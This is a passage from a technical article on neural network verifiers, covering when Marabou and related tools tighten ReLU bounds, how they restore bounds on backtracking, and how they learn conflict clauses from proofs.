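If the solver doesn't tighten at this point, simplex cannot close either branch. The assignment x1 = x2 = 0, f1 = 0 and f2 = 0.2 satisfies all the linear constraints in both and violates only the second ReLU. The solver therefore has to split again on each side:

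| First tightening | Splits on a path | Search states |
|---|---|---|
| before the search | 0 | 1 |
| immediately after the first split | 1 | 3 |
| after both splits | 2 | 7 |

The delay increases the number of search states from three to seven. The size of the increase depends on which neuron the solver splits on. If it splits on the second neuron first, simplex refutes both branches immediately, even without tightening. Early tightening makes the search less dependent on choosing a good neuron.

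In a deeper tree, calling tightening late also delays the discovery of contradictions. Katz and colleagues describe a case in which the fifth of eight nested splits causes a contradiction that the solver discovers only after the eighth. The solver can then undo several splits at once, but it has already spent time on the states in between.

In their results, Reluplex averaged roughly 0.2–0.6 seconds per split for nine of the ten groups of solved queries. A DeepPoly pass over a network of this size needs 3 million multiplications, which take a single core only a few milliseconds. Running a pass at every split would therefore have added very little to Reluplex's running time, even if it had removed only a small fraction of the splits. This estimate does not apply to much larger networks or to verifiers that spend far less time on each search state.

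### What Marabou runs, and when

The first version of Marabou (2019) used heuristics rather than a fixed schedule to decide when to tighten bounds, both for individual constraints and for the whole network. It tightened bounds using the rows that came up during simplex steps, and it passed each bound change to the ReLU pairs involved, which could then return new bounds. For the whole network, it expressed each hidden neuron's bounds in terms of the inputs.

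Marabou 2.0 runs the repeated tightening over all constraints during preprocessing. During the search, it runs a network-level analysis, by default DeepPoly, every time it reaches a new search state. This analysis starts from the latest bounds and passes its results straight back to the search. The step that Wu and colleagues describe as rerun after a split is therefore a forward pass through the network, not another full round of tightening over all rows and pairs.

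Each method can find bounds that the other misses. DeepPoly traces each neuron's linear expression back to the inputs, which takes many multiplications but preserves dependencies that row tightening loses. However, its forward pass carries no information from a split neuron back to the inputs. Suppose the solver fixes the second neuron as active in the two-neuron network, with no property on y. DeepPoly alone still evaluates b1 = x1 − x2 over the whole square and gets [−1, 1]. Row tightening uses b2 ≥ 0 to derive x2 ≤ 0.5. If row tightening runs first, DeepPoly starts from this smaller region and gets b1 ≥ −0.5.

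When the analysis fixes another neuron's phase, the solver could rerun the analysis before continuing. Wu and colleagues do not say whether Marabou does this. A second pass of DeepPoly alone would not tighten any bounds, because the first pass already uses a newly fixed phase in all later layers, and a phase does not affect earlier ones. A second pass can help only if another method has improved a bound between passes, for example by tightening an input through a row. Whether a rerun is worthwhile therefore depends on how much row tightening the solver still does between passes.

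This is less clear when an external linear programming solver replaces Marabou's own simplex engine. In the search loop that Isac presents, the linear solver looks for an assignment, then Marabou checks the activation functions and splits if one is violated. An external solver such as Gurobi performs all the pivots in the first step. Preprocessing, the ReLU rules and the network-level analysis do not depend on the choice of solver, and Marabou can in principle still tighten the original equations. But the external solver holds the rows that pivots produce, and Wu and colleagues do not explain whether Marabou retrieves any of them.

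Reluplex had the same problem with the open-source solver GLPK, so Katz and colleagues modified GLPK to let their code tighten bounds with the rows the solver calculated. Marabou's developers wrote a new simplex engine partly because the usefulness of tightening might depend on the solver's internal state, which is hidden in a black-box solver.

If a verifier cannot read these rows, the external solver still detects any contradictions in the linear constraints, but the verifier loses bounds that fix a phase, such as b1 ≥ 0 from the row b1 = b2 + x2. It can recover them by using the external solver to minimize and maximize each neuron's value, which takes two linear programs per neuron. Marabou 2.0 offers this as an optional analysis.

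A timeout can also trigger tightening in Marabou. In its split-and-conquer mode, the solver divides the query into parts and gives each a time limit. If a part exceeds its limit, the solver divides it again and gives the new parts more time. An example in Marabou's documentation starts with five seconds and multiplies the limit by 1.5 at each division. For networks with at most ten inputs, Marabou by default divides the input ranges, which can tighten all bounds from the first layer onwards. If we halve both input ranges of the two-neuron network, the first neuron's phase is fixed in two of the four quarters and the second neuron's in a different pair. Solving all the parts often takes less total time than solving the original query, even on a single processor.

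### Newer methods for refreshing bounds after a split

Verifiers that do not rely on simplex also have to choose between tighter bounds and more search states. *NeuralSAT*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, describes a verifier that computes bounds after every decision. The verifier assigns a phase to one neuron, then derives further phases by logic alone, using what it has learned from earlier contradictions. Only then does it compute the neurons' bounds, so one computation can take account of several new phases. It can also set up small integer programs to test whether a neuron has the same phase throughout the remaining region. NeuralSAT explores both phases of a split in parallel and computes most of its bounds on graphics processors, which makes frequent updates more practical. It came second in the 2024 competition, but Duong and colleagues do not compare it with a version that updates its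 bounds less often.

Other leading verifiers, by contrast, usually compute the bounds on hidden neurons once, before the search, and then keep them fixed (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025, *Clip-and-Verify*). At each search state they improve only the bounds on the output. This saves time because the hidden neurons greatly outnumber the outputs. Recomputing all the bounds can take 10 seconds per search state for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. However, when the hidden bounds stay fixed, a split has no effect on the phases of other hidden neurons.

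Their method refreshes the hidden bounds without a full pass. The first pass has already produced linear lower and upper expressions in the inputs for every neuron, and the verifier stores them. When it splits on a neuron, it turns the stored expression into a linear constraint on the inputs. It can then use this constraint in two ways:

- Relaxed clipping shrinks the ranges of the inputs and evaluates the stored expressions again over the smaller region. In the example network, this takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.
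- Complete clipping optimises the bounds of selected hidden neurons directly under the constraint. This is slower but gives tighter bounds.

On the two-neuron network, relaxed clipping amounts to row tightening. If the second neuron is active, the constraint is 2·x2 ≤ x1, which gives x2 ≤ 0.5 and then b1 ≥ −0.5. Complete clipping minimises x1 − x2 under the same constraint and gets b1 ≥ 0, so the first neuron is active. Tightening with the pivoted row b1 = b2 + x2 also gives this bound, but tightening with the original rows does not.

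Relaxed clipping also avoids long chains. It applies all constraints in parallel to the same starting region, keeps the tightest results, and stops after one round. If the first neuron is inactive and the second is active, it lowers u(x2) to 0.5 and does not continue the halving chain.

The timing of the call matters even within a single split. When the verifier splits on the input region, it can clip before or after dividing it. Suppose the constraint is again 2·x2 ≤ x1 and the verifier halves the range of x1. Clipping first gives x2 ≤ 0.5 in both halves. Clipping afterwards gives x2 ≤ 0.25 in the half with x1 ≤ 0.5. Zhou and colleagues tested both orders on three competition benchmarks: lsnc, which concerns control systems, ACAS Xu, and nn4sys, which concerns components of computer systems. The table gives millions of search states, with the total time for the clipping methods in brackets:

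| Method | lsnc | ACAS Xu | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | 142.3 | 7.15 | 4.44 |
| relaxed, before the split | 92.4 (99 s) | 3.12 (151 s) | 2.69 (1,194 s) |
| relaxed, after the split | 66.4 (98 s) | 2.56 (150 s) | 2.30 (1,166 s) |
| complete | 5.3 (84 s) | 1.53 (169 s) | 2.14 (2,846 s) |

Moving relaxed clipping to after the split removes another 15–28% of the search states but saves hardly any time. Complete clipping leaves the fewest states on all three benchmarks, but it is the fastest only on lsnc, where it removes 96% of the states. On nn4sys, it takes more than twice as long as relaxed clipping because it removes few additional states. A schedule therefore can't be judged by the number of search states alone.

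Zhou and colleagues compared two verifiers that split on ReLUs, using the same hardware: β-CROWN, which keeps the hidden bounds fixed, and a version that adds clipping. With clipping, the number of properties verified across four benchmarks rose from 334 to 351. This is better evidence for refreshing bounds during the search than the 10% observation, because it includes a run without the refresh. However, the gain is modest and comes from verifiers that process many search states at once on a GPU.

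A linear programming solver would be too slow for updates this frequent. When Zhou and colleagues computed the bounds with Gurobi, limited to ten simplex iterations, one round took 2.47 seconds, compared with 0.0028 seconds for their own method at similar accuracy. To update its bounds as often, a simplex-based verifier has to use faster methods, such as row tightening or a forward pass.

Slow tightening can still be worthwhile if the verifier runs it only before the search. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) adds such a method to Marabou. The method selects two or three neurons at a time and derives linear constraints that those neurons must satisfy together, whereas DeepPoly approximates each ReLU separately. It then tightens the bounds by solving linear programs, working forward from the inputs and backward from the property. Marabou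 repeats this before the search until no bound improves, up to ten times. In later search states it returns to DeepPoly, because the new method would take too long to repeat there.

This version solved 301 of 344 queries, with a limit of just under four hours each, while standard Marabou solved 202. A third version, which derived joint constraints for nearly all undetermined neurons, solved only 94. All three used DeepPoly after the first call, so the differences come from the work done before the search. Shmuel and Katz did not test the new method at later search states or separate the effect of the joint constraints from that of the linear programs. The results show that better initial bounds can help throughout the search, but that computing them can use up the available time.

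Standard Marabou was faster on many easy queries because DeepPoly's bounds were already sufficient without the additional work. These queries cannot be identified in advance, but the verifier could start with DeepPoly and run the slower method only if the query is still unsolved after a short search, much as split-and-conquer mode uses a timeout to determine when to divide a query. Couenne's mixed schedule was a similar compromise.

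## How tightened bounds are undone on backtracking

A bound that the solver derives in one branch of a case split holds only for solutions in that branch. In the two-neuron network, the solver derives x2 ≤ 0.5 after making the second neuron active. If it later backtracks and makes the second neuron inactive, this bound no longer applies. The input x1 = 0, x2 = 1 makes both neurons inactive, and a solver that kept the old bound would miss it. If the query also required x2 ≥ 0.6, that solver would find a contradiction in both branches and wrongly report that the query has no solution.

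A derived bound is valid at the search state where the solver derived it and at every state below that one. Bounds derived before the first split are valid in the whole tree. In the proof trees of Isac and colleagues, each lemma likewise applies to its own node and that node's descendants.

Some bounds hold in more branches than this rule guarantees. With the property y ≥ 0.2, the solver derives b2 ≥ 0.2 from only the property and f1 ≥ 0, so the bound holds in every branch, even if the solver derives it after a split on the first neuron. A solver that records only when it derived the bound will discard it on backtracking. This is safe, but the solver then has to spend time deriving the bound again.

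### Copying the state or recording the changes

The simplest way to backtrack is to copy the whole solver state (bounds, phases, tableau and assignment) at every split and reload the copy later. The tableau takes up most of the copy. For an ACAS Xu network, the 186,000 entries of a full tableau take about 1.5 MB in double precision, while the bounds of all 915 variables take about 15 kB. On a path of 69 splits, the tableau copies add up to about 100 MB and the bound copies to about 1 MB.

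The alternative is to record only what changes:

1. At a split, the solver opens a new level and notes the current length of the record.
2. Before it changes a bound, it appends the name of the bound and its old value.
3. To backtrack, it removes entries from the end and writes each old value back, until the record has the length noted at the split.

*Effective Algorithms for the Satisfiability of Quantifier-Free Formulas* (King, 2014) describes a similar arrangement in the SMT solver CVC4. A counter called the context level goes up by one with each "push" and down by one with each "pop". Data structures tied to this level automatically return to their earlier contents after a pop.

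For an example that forces the solver to backtrack, take the constraint x1 + x2 ≥ 0.01 again, as a row s = x1 + x2 with s between 0.01 and 2. The solver makes the first neuron inactive and then the second one active, and runs one round of tightening after each split. Leaving out y and the auxiliary variables, the record looks like this (the new values are only for orientation):

| Entry | Level | Bound | Old value | New value | Cause |
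|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | u(b1) | 1 | 0 | first split |
| 2 | 1 | u(f1) | 1 | 0 | first ReLU |
| 3 | 2 | l(b2) | −2 | 0 | second split |
| 4 | 2 | u(x2) | 1 | 0.5 | row for b2 |
| 5 | 2 | u(x1) | 1 | 0.5 | row for b1 |
| 6 | 2 | l(b1) | −1 | −0.5 | row for b1 |
| 7 | 2 | u(s) | 2 | 1 | row for s |

Simplex then refutes this branch in two pivots, as before. The solver removes entries 7 to 3, which restores u(s) to 2, l(b1) to −1, both inputs' upper bounds to 1 and l(b2) to −2. Entries 1 and 2 stay because the first split still applies. The solver can now set u(b2) = 0 for the other phase and tighten again.

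### What a long chain does to the record

This record grows with the number of changes, so it can become much longer than a copy of all the bounds, which for the halving chain's network would contain 14 numbers. From its second round on, the chain changes five bounds per round: u(x1), u(x2), l(b1), u(b2) and u(f2). If it runs until double precision ends it, after about 1,075 rounds, the record will have about 5,400 entries. With r = 1.01, it will have about 370,000.

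Backtracking does not need most of these entries, because the solver always restores the values from the start of a level, never intermediate ones. The solver therefore only has to save a bound's old value the first time the bound changes at that level. It stamps each bound with the level at which the bound was last saved, and if the stamp matches the current level, it overwrites the bound without adding an entry. The second level of the halving chain then needs six entries, however many rounds follow. With n variables, no level needs more than 2n entries.

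The stamp has to identify a particular visit to a level, not just the level's depth. Otherwise a solver that returns to level 1 and opens a new level 2 could treat a stamp from the old level 2 as current, skip saving the bound, and later be unable to restore it.

Saving one value per level helps most when a long chain of tightenings runs within a single level. If the solver does only one round per search state and continues the chain after the next split, every level needs its own entries, so saving one value per level doesn't shorten the record. An improvement threshold shortens both kinds of record because the solver doesn't have to undo improvements it rejected.

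### Why the tableau can stay as it is

The record doesn't include the rows or the assignment. By the time the solver gives up the branch above, it has made x1, x2 and b2 basic through two pivots, and the assignment is s = 0.01, b1 = 0, x1 = x2 = 0.005 and b2 = −0.005. The solver can leave the rows and the assignment as they are and restore only the bounds.

King proves that backtracking can safely restore the old bounds while keeping the current rows and assignment. Between its steps, simplex relies mainly on three conditions: the current rows follow from the original ones, the assignment satisfies the rows, and every non-basic variable lies within its bounds. The first two don't involve bounds. The third still holds after backtracking because the restored bounds are never tighter than the ones they replace.

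In the example, the work done in the abandoned branch helps the solver in the new one. The only violation in the abandoned branch was b2 = −0.005, below l(b2) = 0. The new branch allows b2 between −2 and 0, so this value is now within bounds. Both neurons are inactive, f1 and f2 are 0, and the assignment already solves the query. A solver that reloaded a copy from before the pivots would start with every variable at 0 and have to repeat the two pivots.

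The assignment usually needs more work after the bounds are restored. Basic variables may still violate the restored bounds, and simplex then has to repair them. The reversed split also sets a new bound. If a non-basic variable violates this bound, the solver must move it immediately, as King's procedures for adding a bound do. If the variable is basic, simplex can repair the violation later. A neural network verifier also has to check the ReLU pairs, which have no counterpart in King's problem.

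CVC4 also has to update each variable's status, which describes where its value lies relative to its bounds, for example at the upper bound or strictly between the two. In the assignment above, b1 is at its upper bound of 0, but if the solver also undoes the first split, u(b1) returns to 1 and b1 lies between its bounds. CVC4 counts these statuses for each row so that it can recognise a contradictory row in constant time. Restoring one bound may therefore require updating the counts of many rows, which takes linear instead of constant time. As King points out, setting the bound in the first place could already take that long, so restoring it doesn't raise the worst-case total.

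If the solver leaves the tableau in place when it backtracks, floating-point rounding errors from pivots in abandoned branches stay in the rows. Restoring a copy saved before the split would remove those errors. Reluplex limits their accumulation by checking the error regularly and rebuilding the tableau if necessary.

### Splits as bound changes in Marabou 2.0

Restoring the bounds is enough to undo a split only if the split changed nothing else. In the scheme Isac and colleagues describe in their work on proof production, the split into the active phase adds the equation f = b. On backtracking, the solver would have to remove this equation after pivots have mixed it into other rows. Early versions of Marabou avoided this problem by saving the whole tableau at each split.

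Marabou 2.0 now turns every split into a change of bounds. For a ReLU with input b and output f, it does this with the auxiliary variable a = f − b. The same method works for other piecewise-linear functions. For y = max(x1, x2), the solver introduces a1 = y − x1 and a2 = y − x2, both at least 0, and a split sets the upper bound of one of them to 0.

Wu and colleagues found that this reduces the running time of the simplex engine by more than half, mainly because adding an equation had meant recomputing the tableau from scratch. They also report a drastic drop in memory use, but their memory figures compare whole versions of the tool. On 745 queries, median peak memory use was 57 MB for Marabou 2.0 and 604 MB for an early version. Marabou 2.0 was also at least twice as fast on 428 of these queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Other changes, such as faster preprocessing and the DeepSoI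 procedure, also contribute to these differences.

Marabou 2.0 keeps the bounds and the phase of each ReLU in data structures with a context level, an idea its developers took from CVC4. This made the code for saving and restoring bounds and phases much simpler. It also prepared Marabou for learning from contradictions and for adding or removing constraints between related queries.

### Jumping back over several splits

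So far the solver has undone one split at a time, but a contradiction may not depend on the latest split. In the example from Katz and colleagues mentioned earlier, the fifth of eight nested splits causes the contradiction, which would remain whatever phases the solver had chosen for the last three. The solver can therefore undo splits 8, 7 and 6 immediately and then reverse the fifth.

Without this jump, the solver would try the other phase of split 8, then the other phase of split 7, and so on. Three splits have eight combinations of phases, and the solver has refuted one, so it might have to refute seven more.

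The jump is easy, since the solver only has to cut the record back to the length it noted at the start of the sixth split. But the solver also needs a way to determine that the last three splits are irrelevant, and the record doesn't contain this information. If the solver derived both conflicting bounds after the eighth split, both entries are at level 8.

The solver can store with each bound the number of the deepest split it depends on. Bounds from the original query get 0, a bound set by a split gets that split's number, and a derived bound gets the largest number among the bounds used to derive it. In the two-neuron query with y ≥ 0.5, if the solver starts by making the first neuron active, tightening finds f2 ≥ 1.125, which contradicts f2 ≤ 1. The derivation uses only the property, the rows and the original bounds, so the contradiction gets the number 0, and the solver can report that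 the query is unsatisfiable without trying the inactive phase.

This number identifies only the deepest split, so in the example with eight splits, it does not show whether splits 1 to 4 also contributed. CVC4 therefore stores each derived constraint with an explanation, which is the list of constraints that imply it. After a contradiction, it repeatedly replaces derived constraints with their explanations until only the solver's original assumptions are left. In a verifier, these would be the query and the splits.

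Such explanations refer to intermediate bounds. In the halving chain, the bound u(x2) = 2⁻²⁰ depends on the previous u(x1), which depends on the previous u(x2), and so on through about 40 steps. A record with one old value per level omits most of these bounds, so a solver must store them elsewhere to explain them.

Explanations can also contain more splits than necessary. Suppose the third split led to the upper bound u(x2) = 0.4, which contradicts x2 ≥ 0.6. If the second split had already given u(x2) = 0.5, that bound is enough for the contradiction, and using it removes the third split from the explanation. King's solver takes advantage of this by replacing bounds in a conflict with weaker ones as long as they still produce a contradiction.

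### Vectors that justify a bound

A single linear combination of the original rows can replace any series of row tightenings. When Marabou produces proofs, it stores the coefficients of this combination in a vector with one entry per original equation. According to *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), each variable has two such vectors, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, and the solver updates them as it tightens the bounds.

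In the halving chain, the two equations are x1 − x2 − b1 = 0 and x1 − 2·x2 − b2 = 0. Both left-hand sides are zero for every solution, so adding multiples of them to x2 doesn't change its value. The vector contains these multiples:

| Round | Vector for u(x2) | x2 rewritten | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·b2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.75) | 0.25·x1 + 0.5·b1 − 0.75·b2 | 0.25 |
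| 3 | (−0.75, 0.875) | 0.125·x1 + 0.75·b1 − 0.875·b2 | 0.125 |
| limit | (−1, 1) | b1 − b2 | 0 |

The last column uses only x1 ≤ 1 and the two splits, b1 ≤ 0 and b2 ≥ 0, so the vector replaces the list of intermediate bounds. Each round of tightening moves the vector closer to its limit, the row x2 = b1 − b2 from the earlier example, where two pivots ended the chain at once.

A vector can prove a contradiction in the same way. In the branch with x1 + x2 ≥ 0.01, add −1.5 times the first equation, the second equation, and 0.5 times x1 + x2 − s = 0. The result is

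```
1.5·b1 − b2 − 0.5·s = 0
```

With b1 ≤ 0, b2 ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0.01, the left-hand side is at most −0.005, so it can't be zero. By a version of Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, such a vector exists whenever the linear constraints contradict each other. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* also applies the lemma to single bounds. For example, to prove x2 ≤ 0.5, the checker assumes x2 > 0.5 and uses the vector to derive a contradiction.

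These vectors cover only steps through rows. The lemma for a step through a ReLU also contains a vector, but it proves only the bound that triggered the rule.

Isac and colleagues found that proof production added an average of 5.7% to the running time on the ACAS Xu queries. It can need much more memory than the bounds. With 915 variables and 305 equations, two full vectors per variable contain about 560,000 numbers, three times as many as the tableau. When the solver backtracks and restores an old bound, it also needs that bound's vector.

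### Learned conflicts

The vector for the refuted branch also identifies the bounds that caused the contradiction: b1 ≤ 0 from the first split, b2 ≥ 0 from the second and s ≥ 0.01 from the query. So no solution of this query has the first neuron inactive and the second active. Unlike x2 ≤ 0.5, this statement holds in every search state, because it includes the splits it depends on. Such a statement is called a conflict clause, and a solver can keep it when discarding the bounds.

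A conflict clause is useful within the same search only if it leaves out some of the splits on the path. Every other branch of the tree reverses at least one split on that path, so a clause that lists them all never applies again. But if five of eight splits are enough for the contradiction, the solver can close any other branch that has the same five phases without tightening any bounds. If four of the five are already fixed, it can deduce that the fifth neuron has the opposite phase, which gives it a new bound.

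For a network with n ReLUs, a clause with c phases excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ phase combinations. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that NeuralSAT's clauses averaged 16 phases on its largest problem, which had 62,464 neurons, so a clause of average length excluded about 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations. This number greatly overstates the work saved, because most of these combinations cannot occur for any input, and bound tightening would have ruled out many of the others without checking them one by one.

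*DeepCDCL* (2024), a verifier built on Marabou, finds short clauses using elastic filtering, which relaxes the constraints of a contradictory linear program to find a small subset that still conflicts. This requires extra calls to a linear programming solver, so DeepCDCL runs the analysis in a separate thread and processes only the most recent refuted path. It also stores less data for backtracking than the version of Marabou it was built on.

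The proof already contains much of this information. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* introduced an algorithm that finds which earlier lemmas each lemma in a proof depends on. The algorithm was meant to shorten proofs, but the paper also suggested using the analysis to learn conflicts, which no verifier was known to do at the time.

When PICID refutes a branch, it derives a conflict clause from the proof. It first finds the bounds that the contradiction depends on and keeps a minimal set of the lemmas behind them. It then analyzes the proof of each remaining lemma in the same way, until only input constraints and splits are left. Lemmas are numbered in the order the solver derived them, and the analysis of a lemma may use only older ones, which prevents circular reasoning. The remaining splits form the conflict clause, which PICID passes to CaDiCaL, the SAT solver that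 chooses the splits.

Isac and colleagues report that PICID clearly outperforms the two existing tools that produce proofs in the same format. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the learned conflicts, since the tools differ in many other ways. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed an independent check. The proofs don't cover preprocessing, so the checker has to accept the bounds that apply to the whole search tree without verifying them.

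Elsaleh and colleagues even reuse conflicts learned in one query for later queries about the same network, provided that the new query allows no inputs or outputs that the old one excluded. In the two-neuron network, the conflict learned with x1 + x2 ≥ 0.01 remains valid if the limit rises to 0.02. Dropping the constraint invalidates the conflict, because x1 = x2 = 0 is then a solution with those phases.

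Their extension of Marabou stores the conflicts in a pool and loads the applicable ones into CaDiCaL at the start of each query. At every search state, Marabou tightens the bounds and then passes the phases they determine to CaDiCaL, which either reports a contradiction or deduces further phases. Even a clause that lists a whole path can be useful here, because the next query may make the same splits in a different order.

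Reusing conflicts can also give bounds that tightening misses. With x1 + x2 ≥ 0.02 and the first neuron inactive, tightening with the original rows leaves b2 between −2 and 1. The inherited conflict implies that the second neuron is inactive, so u(b2) becomes 0 without a split.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks that involve many related queries: finding the largest safe perturbation of an input, dividing the input region, and finding a smallest set of input features that determines the output. With the method, Marabou ran up to 1.9 times as fast as when it solved each query from scratch.
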